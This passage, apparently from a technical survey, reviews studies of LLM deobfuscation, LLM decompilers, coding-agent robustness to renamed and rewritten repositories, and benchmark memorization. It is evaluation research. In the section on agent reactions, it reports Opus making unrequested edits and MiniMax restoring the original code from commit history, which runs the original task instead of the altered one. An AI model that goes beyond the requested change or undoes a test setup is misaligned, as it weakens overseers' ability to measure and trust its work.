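*JsDeObsBench* contains 36,260 obfuscated JavaScript programs, which Chen, Jin and Lin made by applying seven transformations to solutions to programming problems. They asked six models, all from 2024 or earlier, to restore the programs. On average, 2.76% of the outputs had invalid syntax and 37.40% failed when run. The two conventional deobfuscators they tested rarely failed in either way.

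The models produced simpler code than the conventional tools, with a simplification score 1.72 times as high, and their output looked more like the original. Hidden strings were the hardest transformation for them, and compacted layout was the easiest. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o performed best overall. An analyst who only needs a rough idea of what a script does might reasonably prefer a model's version, but running or patching that version is much riskier.

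These averages combine the effect of losing names with the effects of other changes. Separating these effects requires testing renaming alone, flattening alone and both together, as Le and colleagues did when they compared models with students.

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) distinguishes two changes that don't involve names. Bogus control flow adds branches whose conditions look uncertain but always evaluate to the same result, and instruction substitution replaces simple operations with longer equivalents. The figures below are for decompiled code before and after Qwen2.5-Coder tried to clean it up.

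| Obfuscation | Similarity of text, before → after | Semantic preservation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bogus control flow | 33.2% → 49.4% | 71.0% → 73.3% |
| Instruction substitution | 87.0% → 85.3% | 86.2% → 86.3% |

When code had been obfuscated with bogus control flow, the cleaned-up version looked much more like the original, but its semantic score barely rose. The obfuscated code scored only 71%, although obfuscation is supposed to preserve behavior. Either the decompiler had already lost some of that behavior or the score reflects more than behavior.

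### Decompiled code that reads well but is wrong

The widely used conventional decompilers Ghidra and Hex-Rays leave visible placeholders where they can't recover something. Newer systems use a language model either to rewrite a conventional decompiler's output or to generate C directly from assembly, the readable form of machine code. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) tested whether the resulting code behaves like the original program.

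One example is `decode6`, a function that converts an index into a position on a grid. It divides the grid into bands six columns wide, except for a narrower final band. In a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the final band is four columns wide, and the correct position for index 100 is (12, 6). SK2Decompile is a system that rewrites Hex-Rays output. Its version of the function used one variable for both the standard band width and the width of the current band. When that variable changed from 6 to 4, the function calculated the band's starting column as 2 × 4 instead of 2 × 6 and returned (8, −2).

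The code compiled and passed all ten tests supplied with the function, because none of them reached the final band. It was correct on only 70 of 100 generated inputs, while raw Ghidra and Hex-Rays output was correct on all 100.

To find such errors, Liu and colleagues use differential fuzzing, with inputs that aim to reach as much of the original function as possible. They compare return values, changes to memory and crashes. On three older benchmarks, 4.9% of the outputs that had passed every supplied test differed from the original on at least one input. The highest rate for a single system on one benchmark was 13%.

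They also tested 291 functions from GitHub projects and 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. "Matches" means the code compiled and gave the same results as the original on every input.

| System | GitHub: compiles | GitHub: matches | Vulnerable: compiles | Vulnerable: matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 30% | 27% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra | 90% | 62% | 64% | 38% |
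| DeGPT-Qwen, rewriting Ghidra | 74% | 69% | 30% | 27% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 23% | 19% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays | 80% | 71% | 31% | 25% |
| SK2Decompile, rewriting Hex-Rays | 41% | 32% | 11% | 7% |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 41% | 28% | 23% | 8% |

On the GitHub functions, nearly a third of the LLM4Decompile outputs that compiled were wrong, compared with about 1% for Ghidra. On the vulnerable functions, LLM4Decompile produced correct code for more functions than Ghidra did, but a user can't tell from compilation alone which ones are correct. In 25 of the 183 LLM4Decompile outputs that compiled, the crash that demonstrated the vulnerability had disappeared, which never happened with Ghidra's output. A security analyst testing one of those 25 outputs could conclude that the program was safe.

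Training partly explains the problem. LLM4Decompile learns to reproduce the tokens of the original source, and SK2Decompile also receives rewards for code that compiles and for names similar to the originals. Neither model's training checks how the decompiled code behaves on new inputs.

Rewriting also forces a model to supply details that the binary lacks. To turn a raw memory offset into a named field, for example, the model must choose a name and a type. On GitHub functions, outputs that contained a new field, type or called function differed from the original 53% of the time, compared with 20% for other outputs. Hard functions may lead to both invented details and errors, so the inventions may not account for all of the difference, but they are a good place to start checking.

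The match rates are upper limits, because the generated inputs covered on average 82% of the branches in the GitHub functions and 74% in the vulnerable ones. According to *ExeBench-FHD*, the assembly in ExeBench, one of the older benchmarks, sometimes lacks constants or parameter information that a real binary would provide. A model that reads only the assembly may fail because it doesn't have the information it needs.

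### Wrong names that survive restoration

If a name was false in the original code, conventional tools and language models can both mislead the reader by recovering it faithfully. Guzmán Lorenzo's case study of March and April 2026 tested this with a physics simulation of about 130 lines and a route-finding program of about 110. In the physics simulation, he changed `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping` to `amplification` before obfuscating the code.

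The main experiment had 192 runs under 50 conditions. Of these runs, 183 used Claude Opus 4.6 and nine used the smaller Haiku 4.5, both without tools. When the prompt simply asked Opus to deobfuscate the code, it kept wrong names in every run on both programs.

Asking for checks made no difference, even when the prompt warned that the names might be adversarial. Changing the task itself had a much larger effect on the physics program:

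| Request | Runs with `attraction` | Runs with `amplification` |
|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rewrite with correct names | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Fresh implementations of the route-finding program contained none of the wrong names in five runs.

The model sometimes kept implausible names. It kept `combustion` as a name for repulsion and `invoice` as a name for an estimate of distance, each in five of five runs. But when all the replacement names came from engineering, it corrected them every time. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that it recognized a consistent vocabulary from the wrong field, but names from finance gave mixed results. When heavier obfuscation split `amplification` into fragments, the name appeared in none of six runs, while `attraction` still appeared in all six.

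A second model instance didn't reliably fix the problem. Given restored code with wrong names and correct comments, Opus and Haiku each noticed the conflict in two of three runs, but neither fully corrected the code in any run.

These results are good evidence that Opus 4.6 can keep false names under these conditions, but not good evidence of how often models do so in general. Most conditions had only three to six runs, and five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%. Guzmán Lorenzo checked only selected formulas and values in the fresh implementations, so they may differ from the originals elsewhere. He also operates a website that uses this kind of defense.

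### Choosing a tool and checking the result

For minified code, a formatter can restore the layout safely. A model can then suggest a new name for each old one, and an ordinary renaming tool can apply the list. A mistake in the list produces a bad name, but it can't change an operator or drop a line. The syntax-tree comparison described earlier can confirm that neither happened.

A conventional deobfuscator is worth running first on obfuscated JavaScript, because models had the most trouble with hidden strings and conventional tools rarely broke programs. According to *Stage-Supervised Latent Reasoning for Single-Shot JavaScript Deobfuscation* (2026), one such tool, webcrack, first removes the aliases and wrappers around the string decoder. It then replaces encoded strings with their values, deletes the table, and lastly removes dead code and simplifies some of the control flow. In the example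 above, decoding the string would turn `_0x1c[atob(_0x4f[0])]` into `_0x1c.length`. A model can help with whatever remains, including code the tool doesn't recognize. Webcrack did not fully decode one of Guzmán Lorenzo's builds.

For a binary, the conventional decompiler's output is a safer reference than a model's rewrite, which is useful mainly as a reading aid. For source that needs to run, light editing seems safer than a full rewrite. DeGPT-Qwen, which edits Ghidra's output in place, stayed much closer to Ghidra's match rate than LLM4Decompile did.

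The reliability of a recovered name depends on where it came from. A name that JavaScript or an outside library requires, such as `length`, has to be right for the program to work. A private name from a string table is evidence of what the author wrote, but the author may have been careless or dishonest. A name that a model supplied is a guess. A tester can check the last two kinds of name by running the code. For example, a function called `find_max` is misnamed if it returns 14 on `[3, 9, 2]`, and a force called `attraction` should pull two objects together.

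An analyst can check restored source by running it and comparing its behavior with that of the obfuscated script or binary, even when the original source is missing. Malware needs to be run on an isolated machine. The inputs should include extreme values and reach as many branches as possible, and the comparison should cover changes to memory and files as well as returned values. For `sum_list` in C, the inputs should include an empty array and numbers large enough to overflow. A whole program needs broader tests. *Recompilation Is Not Enough* (2026) uses related official tests and smoke checks to decide whether to accept a repaired binary.

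## Coding agents in rewritten repositories

A coding agent can run a program, which can expose errors it would miss by only reading the code. For example, it can check whether a function does what its name suggests by running it. But it first has to find the function among thousands of files, usually by searching for words from the bug report. Tools can therefore make an agent rely less on names to judge what code does, but more on names to find it.

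### Running code to check an impression

In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) measured how much running code helps models find faults. They inserted 610 one-line faults into short Python solutions to LeetCode problems and altered each faulty program in up to five ways, including renaming, adding dead code and restructuring loops. Two OpenAI models, Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and the open 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.8 then had to identify the faulty line. The models had either no tools, optional tools for running and debugging the program, or the same tools with an instruction to use them.

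| Model | Original, no tools | Altered, no tools | Altered, optional tools | Altered, encouraged tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The alterations did little harm even without tools, and running the code eliminated nearly all of it. But encouraging tool use multiplied the number of tokens by 15 to 27. Luna 6 needed far fewer tokens when tools were optional. It used them in only about 12% of its runs on altered programs, but still made about half as many errors as it did without them.

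In the two sets of variants with restructured loops and conditions, Luna 6 made about 70% of its new errors by reporting the bug in a condition that the researchers had wrapped in a double negation, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. The researchers had stated in the prompt that the program contained one injected bug, so it was reasonable to suspect an oddly written condition, but running the program can show that the condition works.

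These programs are short and come with a precise description, so the models didn't have to search for the relevant code.

### Finding the right file

Bug reports often name the code that needs to change, so an agent can find it with an ordinary text search. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, name a file, class or function that the correct patch changes.

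Xu and colleagues also wrote queries that contain no such names, for example a request for every function with more than 15 parameters that isn't an `__init__` method. LocAgent, a search agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, included the right files in its first five suggestions for 94% of the SWE-bench Lite issues. It found at least one right file for only 55% of the new queries.

This comparison overstates how much agents depend on names, because the new queries are also a different kind of task. A programmer would probably answer the example by writing a short script to count parameters, which LocAgent wasn't designed to do. Newer agents, including some running on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, could evidently find many of the answers, since Xu and colleagues built the answer key by pooling and checking those agents' suggestions. A cleaner test would keep the issue the same and alter the repository.

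### Decoys and other random changes

Mahmud and colleagues did this in August 2026 with 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. They ran each of four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) in two scaffolds on both benchmarks, for a total of 16 configurations. The mini-SWE agent scaffold gives the model only a command line. OpenCode adds separate tools for searching, reading and editing, and lets the main agent delegate work to other agents.

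Each variant combined three transformations drawn at random from the 14 described earlier. For each variant, the tool also drew a random probability of including any given file, so some variants had a few altered files and others had changes throughout the repository. It always included the files that the correct patch edits, and it rewrote 70% of the eligible sites in every included file.

Two of the 14 transformations plant decoys, which are pieces of dead code that contain words from the issue. Suppose an issue says that `sum_list` fails with the message "empty list". The tool might change an unrelated class like this:

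```python
class Settings:
    def load(self, path):
        label = "empty list"
        return open(path).read()

    def sum_list(self, *args, **kwargs):
        if False:
            total = 0
```

Nothing reads `label` or calls the new method, but a search for either name now returns this file, and the agent has to work out that the file is irrelevant.

### Why each run used a new variant

An agent can fail on a variant by chance, so Mahmud and colleagues ran each configuration 20 times on every original repository. They also made 20 variants of each repository and ran the agent once on every variant, which gives a more precise average than running it five times on each of four variants.

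Let $p_V$ be the agent's chance of resolving variant $V$. Its variance across variants, $\sigma^2$, measures how much they differ in difficulty. The average of $p_V(1-p_V)$, written $\nu$, measures the randomness between runs on the same variant. With $K$ runs on each of $N$ variants, the measured resolve rate on one variant has variance $\sigma^2+\nu/K$, and averaging over the variants divides this by $N$. If the total number of runs is fixed at $R=NK$, the variance of the average is

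$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{K\sigma^2+\nu}{R}$$

For a fixed total number of runs $R$, repeating runs on the same variant increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose $R=20$, $\sigma^2=0.02$ and $\nu=0.15$, which corresponds to a resolve rate of about 78%. With one run per variant, the variance is $0.17/20$ and the standard error is 9.2 percentage points. With five runs on each of four variants, the variance is $0.25/20$ and the standard error rises to 11.2 percentage points.

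This design is best for estimating the average, but it can't measure worst-case robustness. If an agent fails its only run on a variant, the tester can't tell whether the variant was hard or the agent was unlucky. To find out which variants are harmful, the tester has to run the agent on each one several times.

Even the average for a single task is imprecise. The 20 runs on the original have a similar standard error, so the drop has a standard error of about 13 points and would have to be at least about 25 points to be statistically significant. Detecting smaller effects requires averaging over many tasks.

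### Small drops and unstable rankings

The resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the drop was statistically significant in 6. If the changes had no effect, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16. The table gives averages over the four models, with drops in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Resolve rate on originals | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
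| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.1% | 1.3 | 2.7 (MiniMax) |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 | 5.5 (Qwen) |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.4% | 1.9 | 6.7 (Opus) |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 | 4.2 (Kimi) |

Mahmud and colleagues report that the ranking of models by robustness depends on the scaffold and the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost only 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent, the least of the four models, but it lost the most in OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus had the largest drop of all in mini-SWE agent and the smallest of the four in OpenCode. They conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and task, and that a result from one combination doesn't predict the result from another.

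Some of this reshuffling is probably chance. The resolve rates in the table imply a standard error of up to 2 to 2.6 points for each configuration's drop, and many of the drops differ by less than that. Each model also chose the decoy keywords for its own agent, so the models didn't face the same variants. Qwen's change of more than 5 points between scaffolds is better evidence of a real difference. The claim that mini-SWE agent is more robust than OpenCode is plausible for SWE-bench Pro, but the gap is only half a point on SWE-bench Verified.

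Three tasks lost between 35 and 50 points each and accounted for about two-thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop. The other 23 tasks lost a little over 2 points on average. The task that lost 50 points comes from Element Web, a chat program written mostly in TypeScript. The transformations apply only to Python files, so they probably didn't change the code Opus had to fix, and the cause of that drop is unclear.

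Mahmud and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the harm is concentrated in a few combinations of task and configuration. But the evidence about which tasks are vulnerable is weak, because only 14 of the 432 combinations changed significantly, and chance alone could produce up to about 22. There is fairly good evidence of a small average effect, since the resolve rate fell in 144 combinations and rose in 79.

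### Higher costs, even when the agent succeeds

The changes affected cost more consistently than success. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of resolved runs rose in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and stayed about the same in mini-SWE agent. These comparisons exclude failed runs, which can be long and would raise the average cost if they became more common.

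Most of the increase in cost came from more expensive steps rather than more steps. Many of the transformations make files longer, so an agent processes more tokens to read the same functions, even if the changes don't make the code harder to interpret. A length-matched control would show how much of the extra cost comes from length alone.

On SWE-bench Verified, Opus in mini-SWE agent took about 20% fewer steps on the variants than on the originals but wrote about twice as much per step. It took fewer steps on all 28 tasks, even though some variants had few changes, and the pattern almost disappeared on SWE-bench Pro. A change this uniform could come from some other difference between the two sets of runs, especially since the original runs for each task finished before the altered ones started. Mixing the original and altered runs in random order would rule this out.

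### How agents reacted to odd code

Mahmud and colleagues read the full records of 20 runs to see why agents failed. They chose most of these runs for unusual results or signs that the transformations had interfered, so the examples show what can happen but not how often.

In one run, Opus searched the Open Library repository for a keyword from the issue, and the results included so many decoy strings that it lost track of the relevant code. In another, Opus noticed the odd conditions in qutebrowser, a web browser, and simplified several of them as part of its patch. Those edits weren't needed to fix the bug, and each risked breaking something. When MiniMax worked with altered code in the same project, it avoided the core files and looked for information elsewhere, which made its search longer.

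Kimi made a more serious mistake in a task from pytest, a testing tool. A test correctly failed after its edit, but Kimi blamed the failure on a string in the code under test that the rewriting tool had split into two joined parts. It decided that its own edit wasn't responsible and submitted the wrong patch. Access to tests therefore helps only if the agent interprets the results correctly.

Some agents undid the changes. In a qutebrowser task, MiniMax checked the commit history, saw that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version before making its fix. A programmer might sensibly do the same, but the run then tests the original repository instead of the variant. If a third of runs on variants ended this way, a true drop of 6 points would be measured as 4. A tester can prevent this by removing the history or making the altered version the first commit.

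### What the drop leaves out

Mahmud and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on the harm such transformations can do, because a search guided by the agent's failures could find worse variants. The changes were also modest, targeting a median of about 7% of source lines for rewriting. Averaging over all variants can also hide a harmful transformation. Only about 40% of variants would include either decoy transformation, so if decoys caused all the harm, an average drop of 2 points would mean a drop of about 5 points on those variants.

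Only about one in five variants includes renaming, and the strict rule described earlier leaves most important names unchanged. The study therefore provides little evidence about how agents cope when a whole repository has unfamiliar names.

Other choices make the test harsher than ordinary refactoring. The tool always altered the files that the agent had to edit, and it took the decoy keywords from the issue itself. The tasks were also ones that Opus had already solved at least once, which leaves more room for resolve rates to fall than to rise, although the fresh runs on the originals prevent lucky first successes from inflating the measured drop. The significance tests treat the 54 tasks as fixed, so they account for randomness between runs but not for the possibility that a different set of tasks would give a different average.

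### Java projects with new names

In his TU Delft master's thesis, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) tested renaming much more thoroughly. A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the result, in this case no effect. Drăgoi used 25 tasks from two Java projects and ran two commercial agents, Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.1-codex). He planned ten runs of each agent on every version of a task.

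The first altered version had about 900 renamed classes, methods and variables. The second also had rewritten loops and conditions, and the third had reordered methods as well. Drăgoi had a language model suggest plausible new names and update the issue text to match. An agent could still search the code for names in the issue, so the test measures the effect of unfamiliar names but not the effect of a mismatch between the issue and the code.

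| Agent | Renamed | Renamed and rewritten | Renamed, rewritten and reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +2.6 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Codex | −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 |

These are changes in the average success score, in percentage points, and none is significant. In a second analysis, which compared ranks instead of averages, Claude Code did significantly better on the most heavily altered version than on the original. Drăgoi suggests that unfamiliar code made Claude Code read more before editing. He also tested whether each task's score stayed within 2.5 points of the original. Across the different transformations, he confirmed this for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex, and the rest were inconclusive.

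These results are less reassuring than they look because the score is the share of tests that pass, not the share of tasks resolved. Most of the tasks Drăgoi examined had 100 to 400 tests. If 4 of a task's 200 tests check the bug fix, an agent that changes nothing would score 98%. Failing to fix the bug in an additional 10% of runs would lower the average score by only 0.2 points, but it would lower the resolve rate by 10 points. Drăgoi's data are therefore stronger evidence against widespread damage to the code than against a moderate loss in the ability to fix bugs.

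He also contrasts the agents' results with those of standalone models, including the drops of up to 70% in output prediction that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported. Those drops are probably inflated, as explained earlier, and they come from different models and tasks. A fair test of whether tools help would give the same model the same altered tasks with and without tools, as Daxerer and colleagues did for short programs.

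Both agents tended to explore more in the most heavily altered version. Claude Code ran 15% more searches and read 16% more lines, while Codex increased both by 14%. Only the increase in lines read by Claude Code was significant, and it came from only 13 tasks. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their rewritten Python repositories, where 82% to 84% of the extra actions went to exploring and locating code.

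*SWE-Shift* (2026) tests a different kind of robustness by changing the workspace while an agent works. Across 17 agent systems, agents that solved a task under unchanged conditions often failed it when the workspace changed. These changes affect the task itself, so an agent has to respond to them, whereas it should be able to ignore a semantics-preserving change.

Measuring small effects on agents takes a lot of money and computing time. On one of Drăgoi's altered tasks, ten Codex runs earned the same score but used between 1.7 million and 19.1 million tokens. The agents' models cost about $1,200 for the whole experiment, which took more than 570 hours of computing time, mostly to build the projects and run their tests. Drăgoi suggests testing parts of an agent separately, such as its search through the repository. For example, a tester could stop each run at the first edit and check whether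 the agent has opened the files that the correct patch changes. This would show whether decoys or new names disrupt the search, without building and testing every patch.

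## Telling memorized benchmarks from dependence on surface form

Most of the tests described so far start from public benchmarks, which current models may well have seen in training. A model that remembers the fix for a well-known bug can lose that advantage when a tester renames the files, even if it reads unfamiliar code well. Its score then falls just as it would if the model depended on helpful names. Either cause could explain GPT-5.2's 23-point loss on renamed CRUXEval programs, since the benchmark has been public since 2024.

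If memorization inflated a model's original benchmark score, its score on the variants better predicts how it will do on new code. If the model depends on surface form, it will also do worse on new code with poor names.

### A two-by-two control

To separate the two explanations, a tester needs original and rewritten versions of two sets of tasks. The model probably saw one set in training and can't have seen the other, because its authors wrote it later or kept it private. If the robustness drops on the two sets are $D_{\text{seen}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$, the part due to memorization is roughly

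$$M=D_{\text{seen}}-D_{\text{new}}$$

The rest, $D_{\text{new}}$, combines dependence on surface form with any difficulty the rewriting adds. If the drops were 12 and 4 points, for example, memorization would account for about 8 of the 12.

| Drop on seen tasks | Drop on new tasks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | None | Memorization |
| Large | Equally large | Dependence on surface form, or harder variants |
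| Large | Smaller | Memorization together with one of the other causes |
| None | Large | Memory that survives the rewriting and hides a weakness |
| None | None | Robust reading, or a test too small to detect a drop |

Memorization can still help a model after a task is rewritten, because the model may recognize the task. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes contamination whose effects persist after rephrasing, translation or restructuring, so a small drop in performance doesn't show that a model never saw the original.

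The subtraction assumes that, without memorization, rewriting would lower accuracy by the same number of points on both sets. This is doubtful if the new tasks are much harder, since a model that solves 15% of them can't lose 20 points. A tester should choose sets with similar original accuracy, or at least also report relative losses. A recent bug in an old project is also only partly new, because the model may have been trained on the project's code.

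Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, ran this comparison on programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, using 167 older problems from September 2024 to January 2025 and 175 newer ones from January to April 2025. They reworded the problem statements and changed the test cases only where the new wording required it. Two models then wrote solutions in five languages.

| Model | Older problems, original → reworded | Newer problems, original → reworded |
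|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.7% → 22.4% | 28.5% → 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% → 34.0% | 37.6% → 31.1% |

Claude's score dropped 12 points on the older problems and not at all on the newer ones, which fits the memorization pattern. Gemini lost 8.6 points on the older problems and 6.5 on the newer ones, which Xue and colleagues attribute to leakage in both sets. But dependence on wording would also produce two similar drops. The rewording probably didn't make the newer problems much harder in general, since Claude did no worse on them.

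Claude may have seen the newer problems in training. Xue and colleagues give January 2025 as the date up to which its knowledge is reliable, but its training data runs to July 2025, after the last of those problems appeared.

### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives direct evidence that models have seen the benchmark. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. It planned its questions using the task's description, correct patch and tests. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer revealed, and the strongest cases were checked again for answers that GPT-5 had given away.

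All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for checking Django usernames, along with the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The comment was in the code before the fix, so the model had memorized part of the repository but not necessarily the benchmark.

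The GPT-5.2 example is less convincing. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact patch, but the model had received a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could guess the fix from that hint. GPT-5.2 also put the new check too early, before the code that looks for a username under a custom field such as an email address, so its version would reject logins that use such a field.

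Another task shows how memory can help a model pass. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI's audit establishes that these models saw some of the material, but it gives no rate of exposure and doesn't measure how much their scores depend on it.

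Chen and colleagues, whose method for reordering functions appeared earlier, tried to estimate the rate of leakage. They gave models a task's identifier and a few pieces of its description, then revealed more in stages, without showing any code. Human experts judged whether each answer contained details that the prompt had not supplied. Every model tested showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and produced details of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

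The 65% probably includes informed guesses, because naming the right file or function counted as evidence of memorization. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time for files outside the benchmark. Patch details are harder to guess, so the 18% is stronger evidence, although some fixes follow easily from the bug report.

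### Rewriting SWE-bench Verified

Chen and colleagues then tested whether agents rely on this familiarity. Their tool, SchrodingerRepo, published in September 2026, rewrites a task in four ways, which they call levels:

| Level | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | A language model rewords the bug report |
| 2 | Files, modules, classes and functions belonging to the project get new names |
| 3 | Functions and classes move within the files that the correct patch edits |
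| 4 | A language model rewrites the code near the bug without fixing it |

The renaming works word by word. If `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, then `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and every other name containing `Query` changes to match. A translator between the agent and the repository shows the agent the new names and changes the names in its commands back to the old ones. The files keep their original names, so the project still runs normally.

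The agent used the mini-SWE scaffold with up to 250 actions per task. Chen and colleagues averaged results over three rewrites of each task. The figures below are resolve rates.

| Model | Original | Reworded report | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
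| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

The full rewrite lowered resolve rates by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points, more than any other single change, and accounted for DeepSeek's entire drop. These drops are larger than most of those Mahmud and colleagues found with random changes, which did not change most important names.

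Gemini's 14.4-point drop isn't comparable with the other models' drops, because Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. Testing it on the other 200 would have shown whether the drop was smaller where the evidence of memorization was weaker. They could also have compared each model's drop on tasks whose patches it recalled with its drop on the rest.

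Agents also took about twice as many actions on the rewritten tasks. The average rose from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek. Most of the extra actions were exploration. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched files, while DeepSeek more often ran small pieces of code to see what they did.

In one Django task, for example, a bug made the display method that Django generates for certain database fields overwrite the programmer's own method of the same name. In the original repository, the agent searched the models directory for `get_.*_display`, found the relevant file at once and finished in 37 actions. In the rewritten repository, the method pattern was `render_%s_label` and the paths were unfamiliar. The agent listed directories, searched source and test files, and built a small reproduction of the bug. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions.

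This agent could solve the task without the familiar names, but it came close to the limit of 250 actions. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the limit rather than an inability to find the fix. Rerunning the failed tasks with a higher limit would show how many.

Renaming removes useful information as well as cues to memorized code. To any programmer, `QuerySet` suggests database queries, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. An agent that had never seen Django might also do worse with the second name, so the drop in performance on SWE-bench Verified isn't enough to distinguish memorization from dependence on names.

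### A held-out control with 19 solved tasks

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 bug reports created after its release, taken from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark. The model resolved 17.27% of them both before and after the full rewrite. The researchers conclude that the rewriting doesn't make tasks intrinsically harder and that the losses on SWE-bench Verified come from removing familiar cues.

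The control fits that explanation but is too small to establish it. A resolve rate of 17.27% is 19 resolved tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 of 46.8 percentage points, or 24% of its successes. The same relative loss here would be about 4 points, or four to five tasks. With one run per version, even five losses and no gains would give a *p*-value of 0.06 in an exact paired test, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

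Repeated runs would reduce randomness within each task but wouldn't add tasks. If one task in ten changes its result between versions, a tester needs about 450 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point drop. The control is still evidence against an 11-point drop on the new tasks, because the model would have lost 12 of its 19 successes.

Action and token counts support the memorization explanation better than resolve rates do. The full rewrite increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% and its input tokens by 255% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 8% and 22% on the new tasks. The rewrite seems to have removed a shortcut that the agent had only on the older tasks. Among the new tasks, the increases were larger for widely used, long-standing repositories, which suggests that familiarity with a project matters as well as memory of a particular fix.

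But the two sets contain different projects, which may differ in size or in how much their names reveal. Chen and colleagues also ran the control on only one model. The control would be more convincing with all four models and enough solvable new tasks to detect the relative loss seen on SWE-bench Verified.

### Old and new Java bugs

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues made a similar comparison in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (April 2026). The older benchmark, Defects4J, contains 854 bugs from established Java projects. The newer one, GitBug-Java, contains 199 bugs from January to October 2023, and they used only those confined to one function.

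They renamed functions, parameters and variables with synonyms and made six kinds of structural change, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Each model received the faulty function, its documentation, a failing test and the resulting error, and attempted every version ten times. An attempt succeeded if at least one of its patches passed all the tests. The table covers only bugs that a model fixed at least once in their original form.

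| Model | Defects4J bugs | Success, original → altered | GitBug-Java bugs | Success, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% → 72.4% | 37 | 68.1% → 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% → 61.9% | 17 | 50.6% → 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% → 51.4% | 15 | 55.3% → 46.7% |

Four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and StarCoder2 7B) lost 7 to 16 points on Defects4J. All seven drops on the older benchmark were statistically significant, but none of the three changes on the newer one were.

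With only 15 to 37 solvable bugs, the newer set is too small to rule out drops of 4 to 6 points. GPT-4o-mini lost more on the newer bugs than on the older ones. GitBug-Java also may not be new to these models, because De Koning and colleagues report training cutoffs of October and November 2023, at or after the end of the period the benchmark covers.

Haroon and colleagues retested each model only on bugs it had originally fixed, which also makes the drops look larger. If a model fixes each bug in a set 8% of the time, the bugs it fixes at least once in ten attempts will average a 14% success rate in those attempts, then fall back to 8% on a retest even if the code hasn't changed. StarCoder2 fell from 13.9% to 6.1%, so this effect could explain most of its loss. It matters much less for Claude, which usually fixed the bugs it could fix at all.

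De Koning and colleagues used negative log-likelihood, the surprise per token introduced earlier as cross-entropy, as a measure of memorization. They computed it on the original Java file for the four open models, since the other three don't provide the necessary probabilities.

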